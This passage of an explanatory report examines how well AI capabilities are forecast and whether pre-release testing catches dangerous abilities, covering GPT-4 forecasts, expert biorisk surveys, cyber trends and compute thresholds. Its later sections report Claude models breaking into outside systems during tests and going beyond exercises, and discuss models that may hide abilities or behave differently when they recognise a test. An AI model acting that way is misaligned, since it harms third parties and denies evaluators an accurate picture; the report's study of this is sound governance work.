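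The first objection is partly right. Within a family, the first component closely follows compute. Across families, it can't reflect only size, as Phi-2 and OPT-66B show. In an earlier study that Kearns reviews, Ilić and Gignac (2024) extracted a general factor from the scores of 591 models and found that parameter count explained only 25 percent of it. The component probably reflects size, data quality and other parts of the training recipe.

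A mixture of this kind can still forecast well if its components keep occurring together. The formula that Ruan and colleagues published for three-digit subtraction shows what could go wrong if they don't. Its largest weight by far is on XWinograd, a multilingual test of working out what a pronoun refers to. If the formula gives a model a 16 percent chance of subtracting correctly, adding 10 points to the model's XWinograd score, with its other scores unchanged, would raise the forecast to 86 percent. Adding 10 points to its MMLU score instead would raise the forecast only to 19 percent.

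Better pronoun resolution probably doesn't cause better subtraction. The formula worked because the two improved together in the models it was fitted to, and that relationship might not hold for a model trained on much more multilingual text.

Contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions, causes a similar error. If Elm's developer had trained it on the maths benchmark and raised its score from 56 to 76 percent, the forecast for the target task would go from 50 to 77 percent with no real gain in ability. Using more benchmarks reduces the effect of one inflated score, but doesn't help if the developer has tuned the model for the whole leaderboard. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for contamination. Testing their formulas on later models rules out some overfitting of the formulas, but those models may have been trained on the benchmarks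 too.

Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, the capabilities influence the scores, and each benchmark has its own error. When fitted to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-bench, it removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on puzzles left out of the fit more accurately than principal components did.

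This supports modelling error separately, but the sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Leaderboards contain many slightly modified copies of the same models, and Ilić and Gignac had cut 3,862 entries to 591 partly for this reason. Kearns removed only models with missing results. Kearns also measures size by parameters alone, although the amount of training text matters too. Predicting existing models' results on a new puzzle is also a different test from predicting a stronger model's results.

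### When no public model succeeds

Even with good components, the last step needs some models that can do the target task. Ruan and colleagues often needed only scores slightly above chance, which is an advance over waiting until a model does well. But their ranges of uncertainty were wider when few models had reached such scores, as with the Persian questions. When they used a newer set of benchmarks, they left out two on which no existing model did well enough, and raised the compute cutoff for others to include more successful models.

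If every public model scores zero on a task, the finer measures described earlier, such as the probability of a correct answer, could help with open models, but companies often don't reveal those probabilities for their own models.

A company behind the leaders can usually place the curve using stronger public models that already do the task. As with the forecasts for Delphi, the company training the strongest model doesn't have that option.

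## How well were frontier models predicted in advance?

Most of the forecasts described so far concern models that already existed. Researchers set aside a large model's score, predicted it from smaller models, and compared the two. This is a reasonable test of a method, but it allows them to try several curves and keep the one that fits. A real prediction must be made before the result is known, name a score or a date, and be checked against the outcome. "The next model will be much better" does not qualify because it is too vague to score.

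Few forecasts about leading models meet this standard. Some come from developers, who know how they will train the next model. Others come from extrapolating from past scores or asking people for their best guess.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known developer forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). One was for the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula

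L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained in the same way with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Here b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and GPT-4's loss landed on the curve. The report shows this on a graph but gives no figure for the error.

The other forecast was for HumanEval, the test with 164 programming problems. OpenAI used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and the formula

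−(average of ln pass rate) = α · C^−k

where a problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and α and k are positive constants.

The score people usually quote is an ordinary average, not an average of logarithms. Suppose a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time. Its ordinary average is 50 percent and its average logarithm is −1.2. A model that solves both problems 30 percent of the time has the same average logarithm, but its ordinary average is 30 percent. A perfect forecast of the average logarithm would therefore leave the ordinary score uncertain. GPT-4 scored 67 percent on HumanEval, and OpenAI published no forecast of that number.

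OpenAI also had to drop the 15 hardest problems, because if a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It plotted the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It says the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

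Those 15 problems are only 9 percent of the test, but they matter most for emergent abilities. The forecast covered problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally, so it provides little evidence about problems they could never solve.

OpenAI gives Hindsight Neglect, the betting task from the inverse scaling contest, as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. The task's solved examples encourage a model to judge a bet by its outcome. A typical question might describe someone who won $10 on a bet that had a 95 percent chance of losing $100, and the right answer is that taking the bet was a mistake.

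OpenAI's earlier models did worse on the task as they got bigger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI reports no forecast for this task, but extrapolating the trend would have given the wrong direction. PaLM had already reversed several of the contest's downward trends. Knowing that reversals happen is not much help, though, in predicting whether the next model will produce one.

The results that made GPT-4 famous had no published forecast either. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth of human test takers and GPT-4 around the top tenth. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training future large models, and hoped others would do the same. Later, Meta forecast Llama 3's performance on a science test and the Marin project forecast Delphi's loss, but each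 forecast covers a single measure. Companies can also choose which of their forecasts to publish, so the published forecasts are probably more accurate than the full set.

### Forecasts by people

Outsiders have less information than developers, but their forecasts are easier to check because they tend to be public. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley launched a contest to predict the best scores that AI would reach by the end of June 2022 on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, the set of competition problems.

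On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1 percent and the best model reached 67.5. On MATH, they expected 12.7 percent and the result was 50.3. They had not expected a MATH score of about 50 percent until 2025, so it came three years early.

Forecasters made their larger error on MATH, where the best score was only 6.9 percent when the contest began. GPT-3 had already reached 43.9 percent on MMLU. Earlier sections described how hard it is to predict progress from fitted curves when scores are still close to zero, and people seem to have the same difficulty.

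The winning MATH score also depended on techniques the forecasters would have had to anticipate. Google's Minerva was PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning, and Google took the most common of many sampled answers to each problem. With a single answer per problem, Minerva scored 33.6 percent, still far above the forecast, so sampling many answers accounts for less than half of the miss.

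Forecasts of dangerous capabilities have been wrong by years. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. One question was when a language model would match a top-performing team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median answer was after 2030. The researchers then arranged a comparison with human teams and found that models had already reached that level.

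The test was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions developed with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, scored 43.8 percent. It also outscored 94 percent of the experts on the same questions from each expert's field.

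The forecast was therefore at least five years too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* treats this mainly as a mistake about the present, since the result appears under a heading saying that experts underestimate current models. This makes the error more worrying in one way, because the respondents only had to judge roughly what existing methods could do, without foreseeing a research breakthrough.

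The experts' mistake about timing also affected their estimates of risk. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if models gained several capabilities, including this one. Someone who expected the capability after 2030 would have used the lower figure for the years before then.

People also sometimes overestimate AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of a randomised trial. The trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, tested whether access to language models helped novices with practical molecular biology. The models helped less than most respondents expected. The median forecaster also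 overestimated how well participants would do with only the internet, predicting that 12 percent of them would succeed at three core laboratory tasks, when 7 percent did.

These two results are compatible because answering written questions is a different task from helping a beginner do laboratory work. Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on the test and overestimated how much they would help beginners in practice. Even a correct forecast of a benchmark score can lead to a wrong forecast of harm if the forecaster assumes that higher scores mean greater harm.

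### Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model "demonstrates a leap" in finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. Whether this was surprising depends on what earlier progress would have led people to expect.

The closest thing to an advance forecast came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its internal estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they represented a new, faster trend.

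The AISI estimates are only implicit forecasts, because they give a growth rate rather than a predicted score for a particular model, but they were made before the results. The estimate had nearly halved within three months, before either model appeared, so a cautious reader already had reason not to trust the slower estimate.

The research group Epoch AI made a fuller check in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and drew a straight line through models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview, a model from April, had a score that the line predicted for November, which put it about 7 months ahead, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

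Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance at this. Some people had understandably doubted it because the model seemed no better than GPT-5.5. Some of the published tests used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and many benchmarks were nearly saturated, so even a much better model could not score much higher on them. Newer, harder tests showed the difference.

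The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Across 21 organisations that Epoch AI examined, serious recorded vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, had already searched its code with several other AI tools. When they used Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

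Anthropic's claim of a leap holds up for exploits but remains uncertain for the other skill. Even the exploit results are a limited guide to real attacks. AISI found that Mythos Preview could exploit weakly protected systems, but had not yet tested it on networks with active monitoring and people responding to an attack.

Epoch AI drew its line after the models came out, so "7 months ahead" is how far off a forecaster would have been with this index and a straight line, not the error of an actual forecast. Different benchmarks would have given a different number.

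In the Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic measured general capability more broadly by combining hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It then fitted one straight line to its older leading models and another to the most recent ones, and compared their slopes. For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year along the first line and 20 along the second, the ratio of the slopes would be 2.

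The measured ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model marked the start of the second line. The range is wide because the second line covers very few models. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's place on the index was uncertain. Anthropic reported that the trend had bent upwards but said it did not know whether this would continue.

However, a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's result for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the trend from before Mythos Preview. That trend rose by about 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of it. Someone who had treated Mythos Preview as an exception and kept to the old trend would have predicted Opus 4.7's score accurately.

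Nobody outside Anthropic knows what caused the jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the model fits the trend once you allow for its larger size and the time that had passed. In *Claude Mythos #3*, he writes that the real break was Anthropic's ability to increase model size again. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, suggests instead that the cyber abilities came mainly from reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that human researchers made the advances it can identify, and that it can't publish the details.

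If size was the main cause, Anthropic could in principle have predicted much of the gain from smaller models, but if the main cause was reinforcement learning on cyber tasks, a curve fitted to pretraining would have missed it. The gap between the early version and the April version fits the reinforcement learning explanation slightly better, because a model's size doesn't change between versions of this kind. However, Epoch AI does not say what Anthropic did between the two.

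### Gemini 4 Argon

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Argon also scored above the steady upward trend in the company's internal capability index. Google attributed this to more compute and more organisational investment, and it found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research.

An outside evaluation, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gave the model 53 points on an index of general ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had scored 30 about seven months earlier. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's smaller and cheaper range, had already scored 41, nearly half of the 23-point gain between the two large models.

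A scaling law can account for compute, and Google knew how much it planned to use, but outsiders didn't. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models* (2026) describes the clearest public hint, which came when Alphabet reported its results for the second quarter of 2026. Pichai was right about the direction, since Google later gave compute as a cause of Argon's result. However, he didn't predict a score, so his remark wasn't a forecast in the strict sense.

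"Organisational investment" is harder to use because no scaling law has a term for it and a company can cite it to explain almost any good result. Argon may also be above the line partly by chance, since a single model's score often lies some way from a trend.

Date-based trends have another weakness: the rate of progress may change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding that Anthropic has already crossed the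 threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as a line fitted to its models from before October 2025 would predict. After one year, they would be where the line put them after two. Google's finding suggests that doubling the predicted rate would be wrong for Google's models. The two companies use different indexes, so some of the difference may come from how they measure progress.

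### What pretraining curves leave out

When OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results, most of the finished model's abilities came from pretraining. OpenAI found that the base model and the version trained further on human feedback did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. A good forecast for the base model was therefore close to a forecast for the finished model, at least on that kind of test.

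That is much less true now, because developers do more after pretraining. For example, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes reinforcement learning on data for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The model also had access to selected high-quality solutions to maths problems. A scaling law for pretraining has no term for any of this. A developer that trains a model on cyberattacks for three months may greatly change the model's cyber scores without changing its pretraining loss.

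A model's scaffold, the software that lets it act as an agent, can affect results as much as a new model can. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to speed up a small program for AI chips. Claude Opus 4.6's best result was a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Mythos Preview, a newer and generally stronger model, reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold. These are best attempts rather than averages, so luck plays a part. Even a forecaster who had predicted Mythos Preview's ability perfectly would have needed to know which scaffold the testers would use to predict its result.

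The amount of computation per answer varies too. Argon and GPT-6 Astra had the same overall score in Artificial Analysis' tests, but Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000. A model's score can also change with the effort setting its user chooses. Anthropic counts each setting as a separate model in its index and uses only the best one for its trend.

One simple form of extra computation, making several attempts at a problem, does follow a fairly regular pattern. For programming tests, Krajewski and colleagues fitted

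ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α · ln C + β · ln k + δ · ln C · ln k

where Q is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, C is training compute, and the other letters are fitted constants (α is negative here, because more compute brings −ln Q down). If ten attempts cut −ln Q in half, a success rate of 20 percent becomes 45 percent. The last term is there because extra attempts reduced −ln Q faster for models trained with more compute. Training and sampling therefore have to be forecast together. The formula covers separate attempts with an automatic check, which is a long way from an agent that works for hours, notices its mistakes and tries something else.

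Suppose a developer predicts that a base model will score 40 percent on a programming test, with an error of at most 2 points. In the developer's earlier models, further training, tools and longer reasoning together added 10 to 30 points. The forecast for the finished system is then 48 to 72 percent, and halving the error in the base model forecast would narrow that range only to 49 to 71 percent.

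Reinforcement learning may have its own scaling laws, but a developer would need separate experiments to find them, and may have to repeat those experiments if it trains on different tasks next time. Trends based on release dates avoid this problem because they include every source of improvement at once. They work as long as these sources together keep producing gains at the same rate. If progress departs from the trend, the trend alone doesn't show why, and someone has to find out what changed.

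### The record so far

The first six rows of the table show predictions made before the result was known. The last four compare a model with a trend. Only AISI had estimated its trend before the models appeared. For the others, the "error" is the model's distance from a line fitted to earlier models.

| What was predicted | How far ahead | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on internal code | 10,000 times the compute | Power law with a floor | On the curve, with no figure given |
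| GPT-4 on HumanEval, without the 15 hardest problems | 1,000 times the compute | Power law for the average log pass rate | Close on most groups, too high on the easiest |
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | 10 months | Forecasting contest | Predicted 12.7%, actual 50.3% |
| Best MMLU score, June 2022 | 10 months | Forecasting contest | Predicted 57.1%, actual 67.5% |
| AI matches top virologists on a troubleshooting test | Expected after 2030 | Survey of experts and forecasters | Reached by 2025, at least 5 years early |
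| Novices with only the internet succeed at three laboratory tasks | Before the trial's results were known | Survey of experts and forecasters | Predicted 12%, actual 7% |
| Length of cyber tasks, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | A few months | AISI's doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months | Both models substantially above trend |
| Exploit development, Mythos Preview | Line fitted afterwards | Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 months ahead (3 to 13) |
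| General capability, Claude Opus 4.7 | Line through Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's index | Less than a month ahead |
| General capability, Gemini 4 Argon | Google's earlier models | Google's internal index | Above trend |

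## Do unpredicted abilities defeat testing before release?

Developers don't have to forecast a model's abilities to decide whether to release it. They can train it first and then test it for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous cyberattacks. If it passes, or if they have safeguards in place, they release it. This strategy, known as evaluate-then-deploy, depends on four premises:

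- The developer tests often enough to catch a dangerous capability in time.
- The tests draw out what the model can do.
- The model's abilities don't grow much after the tests.
- The model can't do any harm before the tests.

If all four are true, releasing a model that passes adds little risk of these harms.

Testing before release can reveal an ability that nobody predicted. Suppose four successive models break into a test network 0, 0, 0 and 60 percent of the time. A developer that tests the fourth model before release will find the 60 percent success rate, just as it would have if the rates had risen steadily from 15 to 30, 45 and 60 percent.

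The jump causes problems before testing. A developer who expected the fourth model to score zero has probably not built safeguards for one that scores 60 percent, and may not have written a suitable test. CSET points out that nobody can predict a capability they didn't think to measure. Staff may also have been using the model inside the company before anyone tested it. A jump therefore casts doubt on the premises about timely testing and about harm before the tests. The other two premises can fail even if every ability improves smoothly.

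### Would smooth progress give enough warning?

Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2023 critique of metrics, drew a reassuring conclusion from it. He told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence arrives, "we should be able to see it coming". According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the critique had "debunked" the original paper on emergent abilities.

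Later research partly supports Schaeffer. Small models contain information about abilities that their ordinary scores don't show, and researchers have extracted it by sampling many answers, giving hints or fine-tuning. But a developer who wants a warning from these measurements also has to know what level is dangerous.

CSET illustrates the difficulty with an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Groups of researchers, some with access to a language model, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological weapons. The models of the time didn't seem to help. To predict when a future model would help, someone would need a continuous measure that rises steadily with scale and the value at which planners start to benefit. CSET thinks such measures may exist but would not be easy to develop.

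The same gap exists for pretraining loss. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). His claim is slightly too strong, since OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's programming results from smaller models, but no comparable public forecast exists for a dangerous capability.

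The level of skill at which a model becomes dangerous also depends on things outside the model. An ability to exploit old software flaws does less damage if hospitals and power companies have installed their updates. Someone could extrapolate a model's skill perfectly and still misjudge the harm if defences change.

### What a test can miss

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the testers may have used a poor prompt or weak tools. Weak tools lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified by 29 points. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and may recognise more often that they are in a test. A model that recognises a test could behave better or perform worse than it would elsewhere.

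Rare behaviour is easy to miss even with good prompts and a cooperative model. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A tester who runs 500 test conversations has a 95 percent chance of seeing no failures, because 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.95. In a million conversations with users, the same model would fail about 100 times. The tester would need about 30,000 test conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

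If a model completes 500 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.6 percent. At that rate, it would fail about 6,000 times in a million uses. The first failures can therefore appear after release even if the model hasn't changed since the test.

If a model produces a working cyberattack once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 50 attempts will miss it 95 percent of the time. An attacker who makes 5,000 attempts and can check automatically whether each one worked will almost certainly get a working attack.

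### Extrapolating to a million uses

Testers can't hold a million conversations before every release, but they may not need to. In 2025, Jones, Tong and colleagues described a method for forecasting rare failures from a much smaller test, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It uses the fact that some requests are much more likely than others to produce a bad answer:

1. For each test request, estimate p, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester can sample many answers or, if the behaviour consists of producing a particular text, calculate that text's probability.
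2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to find the score of the worst request in a larger set, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use the theory to estimate the height of floods too rare to have been recorded. The PassUntil study used the same double logarithm to make tiny success rates easier to extrapolate, but with model size instead of the number of requests.

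In this invented example, the score of the worst request rises by 0.7 with every tenfold increase in the number of requests.

| Number of requests | Score of the worst one | Chance that it gets a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −0.8 | 11% |
| 100,000 | −0.1 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 58% |

A tester who sent each of 1,000 requests once would have about a 98 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answer. The tester could still forecast that the worst of a million requests will get a dangerous answer more than half the time, by measuring the probability of such an answer for each of the 1,000 requests and extrapolating to the larger number.

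Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions. The forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many requests as the small test they were based on, and were good enough to anticipate failures that the test had not produced.

The method works only if later requests resemble the test requests. Attackers look for prompts that work and share them, so they may find far worse ones than the line predicts. The tester also has to choose in advance which behaviour to forecast. The forecast extends a test of one finished model and can't be used to predict how the next model will behave.

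### Testing intervals and safety margins

A model's abilities can also grow after testing. CSET cites chain-of-thought prompting, which made existing models much better at mathematics without further training. Developers can try to allow for such gains, and for jumps in ability between tests, by testing at fixed intervals and setting a warning threshold well below the dangerous level.

Anthropic's safety policy of 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having had twice the compute. The three-month limit helped catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which can happen without new pretraining.

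Suppose a model falls just short of setting off the alarm on one test, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Suppose also that better prompts and tools will later improve a released model as much as tripling its effective compute would. A model released just before the next test could then end up 4 × 3 = 12 times past the alarm, so the alarm has to be set at least 12 times below the dangerous level. A sixfold margin would cover the increase between tests but not all of the improvement after release.

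Converting this margin into a test score requires knowing how steeply the score rises. The curves that Ruan and colleagues fitted to public models show how much the steepness varies between tasks. Suppose a score of 50 percent is dangerous, the alarm is set at 20 percent, and a model scores just below that. After a fourfold increase in compute, the model would score about 50 percent on their curve for answering questions in Persian and about 87 percent on their curve for three-digit subtraction.

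To keep the subtraction score under 50 percent at the next test, the developer would have to set the alarm at about 3.5 percent. At that score, the standard error on a 100-question test is almost 2 points, so chance would cause both false alarms and missed ones. Although both curves are smooth, a margin that is barely enough for one is far too small for the other. The emergence laws of Snell and colleagues forecast where a rise will begin, but not how steep it will be.

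Developers who test more often can use a smaller margin, but thorough tests are slow. CSET notes that the trials of whether GPT-4 helped with biological weapons took almost a year after its release to develop and run. A developer can't repeat a study like that every few weeks during a training run, so it has to rely on quick tests whose relation to real harm is less certain. Tests on copies saved during training also tend to understate the finished model's abilities. Testers can reduce this problem by fine-tuning the copies, but that takes extra work.

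If a developer tests models every few months, the interval between tests has to shorten when progress speeds up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI had published. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, a developer who kept testing every three months would see the loss fall about as far between tests as it used to in 21 months.

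The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges it used little test data. But the example shows why a fixed number of months is a weak safeguard on its own.

### Forecasts in the EU's Code of Practice

In its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, the EU asks developers to forecast as well as test. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter divide each serious risk into tiers, usually defined by what a model can do. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

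Signing the code is voluntary, so developers don't quite have a legal duty to forecast. The law behind the code, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and following the code is one way to show that they do.

The code also asks for safety margins, and for lighter tests at set points that a company can define by time, training compute or stage of development. The margin should allow for improvements after the test and for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability. It should also take into account how accurate similar assessments have been, so a company with a record of poor forecasts has a reason to leave a wider margin.

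A forecast like this can help a company prepare for a sudden jump in ability. If a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its next model will be able to help a novice make a pathogen, it can start building safeguards before training ends. But the forecasts may not be good enough to use. A range such as "between three months and five years" is too wide to plan around. The code doesn't supply a forecasting method, and the few forecasts of dangerous capabilities that have been publicly scored are not encouraging.

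### Compute and loss as triggers

Testing rules must specify which models to test and when. They have often used training compute because a developer can estimate it before a training run starts, without any test of ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that lawmakers relied on compute because they assumed larger pretraining runs were the main route to more capable models. Developers were already turning to other routes, such as having models reason for longer before answering.

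By December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had announced that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, SB 53. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that a rule based on this threshold alone could miss quite capable models. Since June, Anthropic had recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

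Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a certain ability to a third every year. If a model with that ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a similar model will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years and fall below the lower threshold in the third year. The lower threshold will also cover more and more models that are weak by the standards of the time.

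The disclosure matters for international agreements too. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that it undermines proposals to monitor only the largest computing clusters, since smaller unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN adds that Anthropic's figures include the training after pretraining. A commenter replies that "most" does not rule out that the company's strongest models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute still limits what developers can do, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the size of one training run is a weak measure of the finished model's ability.

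Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a better measure than raw compute. Loss reflects improvements in data and methods, which raw compute leaves out. Under his proposal, laboratories would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But it doesn't count what the model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. His post compares losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index. These are some of the figures for OpenAI's models, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary:

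| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on the index differ by 22 points. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would react to a limit. They could change the loss on paper by adjusting the training recipe or the evaluation format. They would also have reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica notes another of Anthropic's concerns in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), that developers held back by a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

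Anthropic therefore wants to combine several measures, which oaoage reports include general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would be harder to get around than a limit on compute or loss. But developers can measure these things only once they have a model to test, whereas they can estimate compute in advance, which is its main advantage.

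### Harm before release

A test just before release can't prevent harm that happens during training, in internal use or in the test itself. Events in 2026 showed that harm during a test was a real possibility. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them.

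In these cases, two of the premises conflict. To find out what a model can do, testers give it tools, turn off the safeguards and sometimes connect it to the internet, which also lets it do the most damage. The conflict can arise even when progress is gradual, but a sudden jump makes testers more likely to underestimate the precautions they need.

Internal use is the larger gap in pre-release testing, because developers use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them to the public. In July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. Anthropic now also reviews models before internal deployment, which moves testing closer to the point where harm could begin. This review still comes after training, so developers also need to test a model during training if it can act on real systems while it learns.

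Anthropic's chief executive proposed a further delay in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also set speed limits, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

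The wait wouldn't require anyone to predict a jump in ability. If evaluators measure the finished model and find it much stronger than the last, they have two or three months to study it before it speeds up the next round of research. The wait is therefore a good remedy for the particular danger that one unexpected advance leads quickly to another.

Somebody has to decide what counts as "much stronger", though, and the dispute over loss and compute shows how much the answer depends on the measure. A series of smaller improvements might add up to a large one without triggering the wait. The 90-day wait is also far shorter than the year researchers needed for the biological weapons trials with GPT-4.

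### What outside reviewers found

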